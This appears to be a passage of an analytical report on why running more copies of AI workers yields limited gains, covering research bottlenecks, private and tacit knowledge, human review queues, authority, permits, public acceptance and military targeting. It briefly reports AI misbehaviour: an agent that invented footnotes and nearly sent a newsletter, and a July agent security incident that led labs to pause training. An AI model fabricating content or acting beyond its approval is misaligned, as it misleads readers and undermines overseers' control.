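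Even a real acceleration can stop early if AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two algorithms that every training run needs. Suppose each accounts for 50 of a run's 100 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5. Training cannot become more than twice as efficient unless someone improves the first algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as running a model faster, and less with new model designs.

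### Research tasks that stay slow

Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist, extends the question to all of science. The laboratory in his model of complementary research tasks has a fixed budget and spends it where it speeds up progress most. Let r be the share of today's budget that goes to tasks AI can't speed up. If AI became infinitely productive at everything else, progress would initially speed up by a factor of

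(1/r)^(1/(1−σ))

In his main examples, Benjamin Jones sets σ to 0.5, so the exponent is 2. He starts with a budget that spends two thirds on people and one third on machines, materials and buildings.

| Tasks that stay slow | r | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All human tasks and half the non-human ones | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Three quarters of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
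| A tenth of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The second row matches the earlier example in which copies did a third of the work, but the ceiling is 2.25 instead of 1.5 because the laboratory can reinvest its savings. Once AI does a third of the work for almost nothing, the laboratory can use the savings to employ 1.5 times as many people, which multiplies the earlier ceiling by 1.5. This assumes it can hire them at the old wage, which may fail if every laboratory tries to hire at once.

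A tenfold speed-up requires r to fall below about 32%, so AI must take over more than half of the tasks people now do. More copies of the same AI can bring a field closer to its limit, but they can't reduce r. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes progress that gets more AI work out of each chip from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do.

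Some evidence supports a σ of 0.5. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that contributions were complementary in every field, with a σ of about 0.5 in the typical one. But they studied differences between people, and machines may combine with people differently.

### Proofs, proteins and crystals

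Benjamin Jones expects r to be small in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and large in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experimentation.

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. A wrong attempt uses only the compute needed to produce and check it, so AI workers can try thousands of approaches and discard nearly all of them without taking up anyone's time. In January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof in Lean. Mathematicians still had to work out what Erdős had meant to ask, because his original wording was faulty and Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the right one.

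A biologist who takes two days to design an experiment, ten days to grow cells and two days to analyse the results can complete 26 rounds a year. If AI workers did the design and analysis instantly, she could complete 36, but adding more AI workers would not increase that number because the cells would still take ten days to grow. The AI workers could plan a hundred different cultures for each round, if the laboratory had enough incubators. That would help a lot if the hundred experiments were independent, but not if each depended on the result of the one before.

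OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment of this kind in February 2026. GPT-5 designed tests for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best of them cut the protein's cost by 40%. The work took six rounds because GPT-5 used each round's measurements to design the next. More copies of GPT-5 could have shortened the planning between rounds, but they could not have sped up the chemical reactions.

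Materials scientists face similar waits. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted hundreds of thousands of stable new crystals, but to use one, a laboratory still has to mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the result. Benjamin Jones argues that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, brought an enormous gain in one important task but did not by itself speed up drug design much. New drugs must also pass clinical trials, which are a legal requirement as well as an experiment.

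### Choosing experiments instead of adding them

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which five work, and each full-size test uses one unit of compute. Testing them all would use 100 units. If a researcher can rule out 80 of the bad ideas by thinking, the laboratory can find the same five with 20 units. Even a researcher with perfect judgement would need five tests to confirm the results, so better judgement can replace at most 95 tests.

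The laboratory could instead test all 100 ideas at a hundredth of full size, using one unit in total, and then repeat the best ten at full size. Both rounds together would use 11 units. But if two of the five good ideas work only at full size, the small tests would probably eliminate them. Choosing ideas better therefore replaces full-size experiments when past results, theory or small tests predict their outcomes.

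There is some evidence that AI researchers can use compute for thinking in place of some of the compute they would use for experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose and interpret AI experiments. It measures success as a compute multiplier, a standard measure of how much compute an improvement is worth. Claude Opus 5 achieved higher multipliers as it generated more tokens, across four settings. In one of them, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, unless the experiment finished first. But the gain came from one AI researcher thinking for longer, and it isn't clear that several copies thinking separately would do as well.

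*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a case in which more resources would probably not have helped. A team led from Princeton gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of credits and compute, and six days. The agents proposed some directions that impressed expert reviewers, but soon abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, agents that give up on a good idea after one bad test need better judgement, and copies with the same judgement would probably give up on it too.

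## Can AI workers do without private data, tacit knowledge and practice?

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and judgement, so every copy lacks any fact the model didn't learn in training.

An AI worker may lack a firm's private records, such as contracts, machine logs and customer complaints, which are written down but closed to outsiders. It may lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder can't fully put into words. It may also lack feedback from acting in the world, which is the only way to learn some things, such as whether customers will accept a higher price.

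In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave a general reason to expect such gaps. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place and is scattered among the people who deal with them. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central planner because they lump together ships that differ in ways that matter to the shipper.

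Hayek was arguing against planning by a single authority, and a million AI copies need not act as a single authority. Each could work in a different warehouse and track its stock and orders, if the owner gave it access. Copies can also use prices, which Hayek thought conveyed much of the scattered knowledge. A manufacturer that uses tin can tell from a higher price that tin has become scarcer, without needing to know why.

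### Inside a company's files

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, and set AI agents eight tasks based on events in its history. In some runs, the agents could open all the hundreds of files that an employee in that job could see. In others, they received only the files that an industry expert had picked for the task, typically nine. They met 68% of the grading criteria with all the files and 77% with the expert's selection.

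Nearly all of the difference came from whether agents found the right file. Once they had read the relevant evidence, they met about five in six criteria under both conditions. The published counts imply that they met only about a quarter of the criteria whose evidence they never reached. These two rates are the study's closest comparison of work with and without company knowledge, although criteria with hard-to-find evidence may be harder for other reasons.

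Extra copies could help here by dividing up the files, but they would help less when the files are misleading. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested agents on a fictional company with some misleading records. In one case, the contract database shows that a customer is owed no discount, but a salesperson promised one on a recorded call. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts. On two questions that required choosing among similar records, the agents together succeeded once in 84 attempts. At that rate, a thousand copies would give about 12 right answers, and the owner would still have to work out which ones they were.

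These agents at least had access to the company's systems. Without that access, running more copies of an agent does not supply the information it lacks. *Labor, Despite AI*, a set of preliminary slides by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues that links surveys of American firms to tax records, reports that in-house data and talent are important for adopting AI.

### What people know but can't explain

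The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, cannot say how she keeps her balance. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) extends the point to medicine, where textbooks list the symptoms of a disease but students learn to recognise it only by practising on patients.

Much of what firms call tacit knowledge has just never been written down, and an AI worker can get it by asking employees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned simulated employees to reconstruct the description of a database and recovered 94.9% of it, often without speaking to the person who first knew it. Real employees have less time and may have reasons to withhold what they know. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that explaining their organisation to coding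 agents is already a burden on senior engineers. More AI workers would add to that burden unless they shared with each other what each engineer told them.

Skill that nobody can explain is harder to acquire, but an AI worker doesn't need an explanation if it can learn from examples. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15%, and by up to 30% among the less experienced. The assistant had learned from past conversations, and the economists who ran the study suggested that it passed on the habits of the best staff. It could learn those habits because the company had recorded the conversations and their outcomes, but few firms have comparable recordings of welders or nurses at work.

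### Raising the yield of a chip factory

Suppose a factory makes 500 chips on each silicon disc, or wafer, and 300 of them work, a yield of 60%. Of the 200 that fail, 80 fail for reasons that could be found from the factory's records, 50 for reasons that only its operators know, and 70 for reasons that nobody knows yet. The owner rents a thousand copies of an AI worker to raise the yield.

Without access to the factory, the copies can read textbooks, research papers and some machine manuals. They would all produce much the same list of possible causes, such as dust, misaligned layers and uneven etching. The factory's engineers already know that list. They need to find out which problem affects which machine, and no public document contains the answer.

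If the owner shares the records, the copies can compare each wafer's test results with the logs of every machine it passed through. They might discover that chips near the edge fail mostly on wafers from one etching chamber. Fixing all such faults would save 80 chips per wafer and raise the yield to 76%. A thousand copies might finish the analysis sooner than ten, but the gain would still be 80 chips per wafer.

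The operators also know things that the copies don't. One has noticed that a machine spoils its first wafers after standing idle, so she runs a few blank wafers through it first. This step isn't in any manual, and the night shift skips it. She would tell a copy about it if asked. She can also hear when a pump is about to fail, but can't say what changes in the sound. To learn that, the copies would need recordings of many pumps, including some that later failed, so someone would have to install microphones and wait for failures. If the copies learned everything the operators know, the yield would reach 86%.

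The last 70 failures depend on combinations of machine settings that the factory has never tried. A wafer can take three months to go through the whole process, which allows about four rounds of full tests a year. If the factory uses 250 wafers in each round and tries each combination on five, it can test 50 combinations per round, whether ten copies or a thousand propose them.

Even that number is optimistic. Five wafers carry 2,500 chips, and at a yield of 86%, two such groups typically differ by about one percentage point by chance alone. To detect a real one-point improvement, the factory would need about 20 wafers per combination, and more if chips on the same wafer tend to fail together. It could then test only a dozen combinations per round. Engineers can speed up some tests by running only part of the process, and copies can help choose which combinations to try, but no one knows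 the yield of the finished chips until the factory makes them.

A rival with the same machines and the same AI model could therefore have a much lower yield. Hayek thought it was common knowledge among businesspeople that firms with the same technical facilities can have very different costs.

### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to almost every skill outside programming. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep getting better at its own tests while improving much less at real work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed therefore disputes the expectation that once AI systems can do AI research, they will soon surpass people at everything without leaving the data centre.

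Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, where an engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects a single weakness. Programming was unusually easy to practise because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares learning from such text to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

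Reed argues that AI can't make up for missing data by becoming more sample-efficient, which is the usual answer, because learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because building a simulator would require knowing in advance how customers, voters or rivals will react. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into a smaller version of this problem. It trains its coding agent on the reactions of real users, partly because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

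Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess, and it is probably too strong. A newly hired engineer has never seen this chip factory either, yet she becomes useful within months. She needs access and time, and what she learned elsewhere helps her interpret what she sees. An AI that could learn on the job as she does would have much less need for records from before it started. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

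Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues the opposite. It says that a training method can work on new tasks even when the system it trained can't do them. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, produced programs that mastered both. A method developed on digital tasks might therefore also work in factories and hospitals. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each one.

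Forethought's reply depends on a learning method that doesn't exist yet. Forethought accepts that today's methods need far more data, but expects AI researchers to invent better ones. Until they do, Reed's argument is especially strong for additional copies, because they bring neither new examples nor a better way of learning from them.

### Passing on what one copy learns

When one copy of an AI worker learns something, a company can give that lesson to all the other copies at once, whereas an engineer who learns why a machine fails has to teach her colleagues one by one. A thousand copies in a thousand workplaces would also encounter more unusual cases than one copy could, so wide deployment might produce the data that Reed says are missing.

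Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran a simple test of whether an AI agent can learn from practice. The agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and saved lessons in a memory it could search on later attempts. With the open model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without the memory when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. Showing it the correct actions after each failure raised this to 2.6 times as often as the agent without the memory. Each of the two models tested also did better when it could read the memory the other had built.

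These results probably overstate what a bank would gain. The researchers' company sells the memory system. The feedback was free of errors, and the requests were repeated exactly, so an agent that had seen the correct actions had in effect seen the answer. Even so, the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded in only 40% of its attempts, up from 25%. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that agents often drew too much from their latest experience or failed to reuse what they had learned. Special memory systems did worse than leaving earlier experience in the text that the model reads.

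Cursor's model for predicting a programmer's next edit handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions users accept. Cursor reports that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The gains were smaller for its coding agent, whose edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and whose complaints fell by 3.13%, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Users supply the feedback in both cases, so running more copies of the models for the same users would add little feedback.

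*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which every task done by a person or a machine produces data that make machines better at that task. An extra copy of an AI worker is therefore worth more than its immediate output, because its work also adds data. Machine productivity grows with the amount of data raised to a power η between 0 and 1, so each further batch of data helps less.

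If the tasks are complements, machines in this model eventually take over nearly all of them. When the stock of machines is fixed, the last tasks take a long time to automate because the share left to people falls as a power law. If that share halved between the fifth year and the tenth, for instance, it would halve again by the twentieth year and again by the fortieth. If data from one task also helps with related tasks, a group of closely related tasks may be automated quickly, before the rest of the economy. With a growing stock of machines, the model predicts explosive growth.

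### Who can refuse

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, all machines doing a task benefit from the same stock of data, but real firms can keep their data private. Suppose a thousand copies work in 100 chip factories, ten in each. If the factories don't share what their copies learn, each copy learns only from the ten in its own factory. If they share it, every copy can draw on 100 times as much experience, which at η = 0.5 would make it ten times as productive. The gain falls to about 3.3 times if experience from another factory is worth only a tenth as much as a factory's own.

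Firms have good reason to refuse to let AI companies train on their data. A factory's knowledge of how to reach a high yield helps keep it ahead of competitors that can buy the same machines. Forethought notes that AI vendors now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It thinks AI companies could eventually offer a firm more for its data than the firm expects to earn by keeping the data private, since the resulting AI would be useful throughout the economy. But it considers it more likely that firms will sign exclusive agreements, under which an AI trained on one firm's data works only for that firm. Such agreements give up most of the advantage of passing lessons between copies of an AI.

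Deployment therefore does most to close the gap in feedback, because copies produce feedback as they work. It closes part of the gap in tacit knowledge if firms also record their skilled staff. However many copies a country runs, a firm's private records and the lessons that copies learn inside it stay private unless the firm agrees to share them. Reed concludes that the holders of such data have more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests that an AI company could avoid asking them for data by building its own factories and recording the workers there, but it would need land, machines and several years.

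## How much AI work can people review, approve and accept?

Even an AI worker that has all the knowledge it needs depends on people to check, approve or buy its work, and a country doesn't get more of these people by adding chips.

People's time limits what extra copies can add, just as the workshop stage did in the earlier example of a three-hour job. If a manager must spend one hour of a ten-hour job reading the result and deciding whether to use it, extra copies can make the job at most ten times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If people must do the work that takes up a share h of the original time, and N copies divide the rest, the job becomes 1/(h + (1−h)/N) times as fast, which approaches 1/h as N grows.

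The law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. Extra AI copies can keep adding value by improving a market study if the manager can approve it in an hour whether it rests on nine hours of AI work or 900, but not if she has to read everything they write.

### A full queue

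Suppose a software firm employs five reviewers, and each can check 20 small code changes a day. Each AI copy submits five changes a day, so 20 copies keep the reviewers fully occupied. Adding more copies lengthens the queue without increasing the number of changes finished. With 40 copies, 200 changes arrive each day and the reviewers check 100, so 2,000 are waiting after 20 working days.

Delays begin before reviewers are fully occupied. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts and find that the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time in use. In the example, if changes arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average wait is about 20 minutes with 16 AI copies working and an hour and a half with 19.

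Fast drafts may not save reviewers any time. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change herself and 15 minutes to check one that an AI wrote. If one AI change in five contains an error that she misses and later spends four hours repairing, each AI change takes 63 minutes of her time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers have good reason to check less carefully, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence of this from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

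The firm can use its extra copies by accepting some unchecked changes. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, a sound change is worth $100, and reviewers catch every fault they look for. A checked change is then worth $95 on average. The table shows the average value of each change beyond the 100 that the reviewers can check.

| What happens to the extra changes | A missed fault costs $1,000 | A missed fault costs $3,000 |
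|---|---|---|
| They wait in the queue | 0 | 0 |
| They go through unchecked | $45 | −$55 |
| They pass an automated check that catches 80% of faults | $85 | $65 |

Reviewers can also choose which changes to check. If the riskier half of the 200 changes contains eight of the ten faults and reviewers check that half, the firm gains $13,000 a day even when each missed fault costs $3,000, compared with $9,500 from 20 copies. If reviewers check a random half instead, the firm gains only $4,000.

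Human review is therefore partly a choice, and a rival country could decide to do less of it. Extra AI copies would then become valuable again where mistakes do little harm or where software can find them. Where mistakes are serious and hard to find, as in aircraft control software, each additional unchecked change would make the rival worse off. Automated checking is the most attractive alternative to human review, but a checker built on the same model that did the work may miss the same mistakes.

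### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that others review before it joins the main program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

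He et al. studied a company where, by April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, they attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI itself. The exact size is uncertain because the company didn't assign the AI tools at random.

The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

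| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Careful review per person therefore hardly grew, and the company kept up by letting work skip it.

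This did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, so harm may appear later. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. Its spending per developer on Claude Code, the main tool, rose twentyfold in nine months while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, although some of the increase in spending probably came from developers switching from another tool.

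*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic too, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes. The open-source project Pi instead automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, according to the programmer Armin Ronacher.

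### From code to software that people use

A merged change still has to become part of a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. With all three, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

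Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. Their estimates imply a σ of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With a σ of 0.25, if AI copies do half the work of a stage, adding unlimited copies can raise the stage's output by at most 26%.

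Users limited the gain further. More new apps appeared in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues measured use by ratings or downloads. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. These numbers also leave out some of the benefit, because a release with three times as many improvements counts as one release and the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

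Research at AI companies shows the same dependence on people for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by its human researchers. Yet over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If the interventions and the final check took half an hour per task, a researcher who did nothing else could supervise 16 such tasks in an eight-hour day. Running more copies of the same agent would not raise that number, though better agents would.

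### Who may sign

Attention is the time to examine something. Authority is the right to spend, sign or hire, and it usually comes with a duty to answer for the result. An AI worker can compare 500 suppliers in an hour, but if only the finance director may sign contracts above $50,000, any larger contract must wait for her, however many AI workers recommend it.

Owners have reasons to withhold authority from AI agents even when they lack the time to exercise it themselves. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer describes letting ChatGPT's agent copy an article into a newsletter. The agent invented the footnotes, and the writer panicked when its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that can publish on its own saves the writer more time than one that prepares a draft, but its mistakes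 reach readers before anyone can correct them.

The law allows people to delegate a good deal to software. Most American states have adopted a 1999 model law under which two pieces of software can form a binding contract without anyone reading it. But firms are responsible for the actions of the software they use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Some decisions also require a particular person, such as the chief executive who certifies an American company's accounts or, in many armed forces, the officer who commands a weapon.

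Authority can become harder to delegate as a firm adds copies of the same AI model. Suppose a firm lets each of 1,000 clerks spend $500 a day, and each clerk independently wastes the money on one day in a hundred. The firm loses about $5,000 a day. If 1,000 copies of one AI model share a flaw that shows up on one day in a hundred, the average loss is the same, but the firm loses $500,000 in a single day. A firm that couldn't survive such a day would have to give each copy a smaller budget or use different models.

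A government could instead excuse firms from liability for their AI systems' mistakes. Those firms would delegate more work to AI and get more from each copy of it. Their customers and suppliers would bear the losses, and some would probably insist on a human signature or trade with someone else.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI developers deliberately make human understanding a limit on AI output. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could, work on that piece would stop until someone did. Bodkin and colleagues fear that this limit will otherwise disappear through neglect. They cite experiments in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without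 it. If that result holds more widely, dropping human review today would also leave fewer people able to do it later.

### When developers held work back

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own systems because the companies lacked sufficient safeguards. After a July security incident involving its agents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Both companies had the chips and models for this work, so extra AI workers could have shortened the pauses only by helping to build the safeguards.

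In August, OpenAI tightened its restrictions on work on its Astra model because the model might be able to hack. OpenAI's figures show that the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the total barely changed. Researchers had presumably put the more valuable work first, so each chip was worth somewhat less under the restrictions but still had considerable value.

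A less cautious company or country could have continued, gaining several weeks but accepting a higher risk of another incident, which might have harmed people outside the company. The pauses are therefore weak evidence for a lasting limit on AI work, but they show that a developer can't always use as many AI workers as its chips could run.

### Trials and permits

Legal approval can take much longer than a company's own review. The drug figures in the table are average times for successful drugs for 2011–2020 and come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group. The San Francisco figures come from a 2023 review by California's housing department, which found the city the slowest in the state. The White House's environmental council calculated the time for environmental studies completed in 2010–2018.

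| Stage | Average time | AI workers can shorten | AI workers can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | Design, paperwork | Watching volunteers for side effects |
| Drug, phase 2: first signs of benefit | 3.6 years | Finding patients, analysis | The course of the disease |
| Drug, phase 3: large comparison | 3.3 years | Choosing hospitals, analysis | The course of the disease |
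| Drug, regulator's review | 1.3 years | Writing and checking the application | The official decision |
| San Francisco housing, planning approval | 523 days | Drawings, studies | Hearings, notice periods |
| San Francisco housing, building permits | 605 days | Checking plans against the codes | Sign-off by each department |
| Large American project, federal environmental study | 4.5 years | Drafting, answering comments | Wildlife surveys, consultation |

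The stages of drug development add up to 10.5 years. If AI workers cut a third from each stage, a drug would still take seven years, and an instant decision by the regulator would save only 1.3 years. Having more candidate drugs would not shorten the wait for any one of them, and each would need its own trial volunteers.

Governments can change these times much more than extra workers can. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer in April 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. The companies overlapped the trial phases and started production before they had results, and the virus was so common that the trial quickly recorded enough infections. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine before the large trial had even begun. That vaccine later proved effective, but about four in ten drugs that enter phase 3 never advance to an application for approval.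 A country that abolished phase 3 would get its drugs about three years earlier, but many of them would not work or would do more harm than good.

Approving a power line can take even longer than approving a drug. Developers proposed SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023. Such delays add to the wait for grid connections. AI workers could draft the studies and redraw the route after each objection, but they could also write objections for the line's opponents, so the process might not get any shorter.

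In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit on the longest kind of federal environmental review. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles adopted software that checks building plans. A country that dropped public consultation altogether would build sooner, but people living near its projects would bear more of the noise, pollution and mistakes.

It is less clear how much a whole economy would gain. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research on American firms over four decades, which found that they still got as many ideas from their research spending and turned ideas into growth about as well as before. Something common to all firms was slowing them down. Regulation is one possible cause, but another study the paper cites found that federal rules alone couldn't explain the decline in business dynamism.

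### Work that buyers want from a person

Buyers may also refuse AI work that is legal and good. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. Harvard D3 reports that they rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good or cheap the AI was. An extra AI worker would have no value as a replacement in these jobs, but nearly all respondents approved of AI as a tool for the people doing them.

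Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that some tasks stay human because they require first-hand experience that no training data contain, and not only because of taste. His example is a teacher who notices that a pupil has stopped listening. In his model, these tasks stay human however cheap computing becomes, and the wages for them rise as AI takes over the rest. This follows from his assumptions that AI has none of this experience and that nothing else can replace it in these tasks. If recordings of good teachers turned out to be an adequate substitute, the limit would be another shortage of data and might not be permanent.

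People's stated preferences can also differ from what they pay for. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,025 people designed or bought simple computer games. Human designers worked with an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone made other games. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute and 37 cents for a human-designed one. They also offered less for games by creative professionals than for the AI's. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two premiums could easily be due to chance.

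The experiment provides little evidence about therapists or priests, because playing a game for a minute involves no relationship with its designer. It does suggest that the preference for human work is weak when the buyer only wants the product, as is the case for most goods that countries trade.

Governments have less control over public acceptance of AI workers than over permits. They can license or ban AI therapists, but they can't make patients want one. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes surveys in which most American opponents of AI said they would still oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial. A country whose people object less could use AI workers for more of its care and teaching and free staff for other work. But if its patients and pupils valued human company, they would lose something that output figures don't measure.

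## What limits the military value of more AI workers?

Armed forces need aircraft, missiles and commanders to act on what their AI workers find. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is probably the largest test so far. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that suggests targets by combining satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Yet O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) found no decisive outcome nearly nine months after the war began.

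### From finding a target to checking the damage

American planners follow a 72-hour routine for air strikes that they prepare in advance. The table is based on the stages in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The table adds sensing at the start, and some stages overlap.

| Step | Usual time | More copies can speed up | Still depends on |
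|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the area | Continuous | Searching images and signals | Satellites, drones, radars |
| Setting objectives | 12 hours | Drafting options | Commanders' judgement |
| Choosing targets | 24 hours | Comparing reports, updating the list | Recent intelligence, approval |
| Assigning weapons and aircraft | 30 hours | Scheduling | Missiles, aircraft, crews, refuelling tankers |
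| Writing the orders | 6 hours | Nearly all the drafting | Review and approval |
| Striking | 24 hours | Warning crews, changing routes | Aircraft, munitions, working communications |
| Assessing the damage | During and after the strike | Comparing images | A sensor that can see the target |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut scheduling from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. Commanders could then swap dozens of targets a day or two before a mission, which planners now struggle to do. Faster scheduling would let each mission use newer information, but it wouldn't increase the number of missions, because planners already produce new orders every day and the number still depends on aircraft, crews and tankers.

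Even scheduling requires facts that AI workers may not have. Software that assigns long-range missiles to pilots needs a record of which pilots are qualified to fire them, and often only a pilot's squadron has that record. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that getting access to such data will be harder than writing the software.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for AI's military value comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco relied largely on interviews with people involved in the project. Part of the gain came from giving soldiers direct access to satellite data and passing requests digitally instead of by hand.

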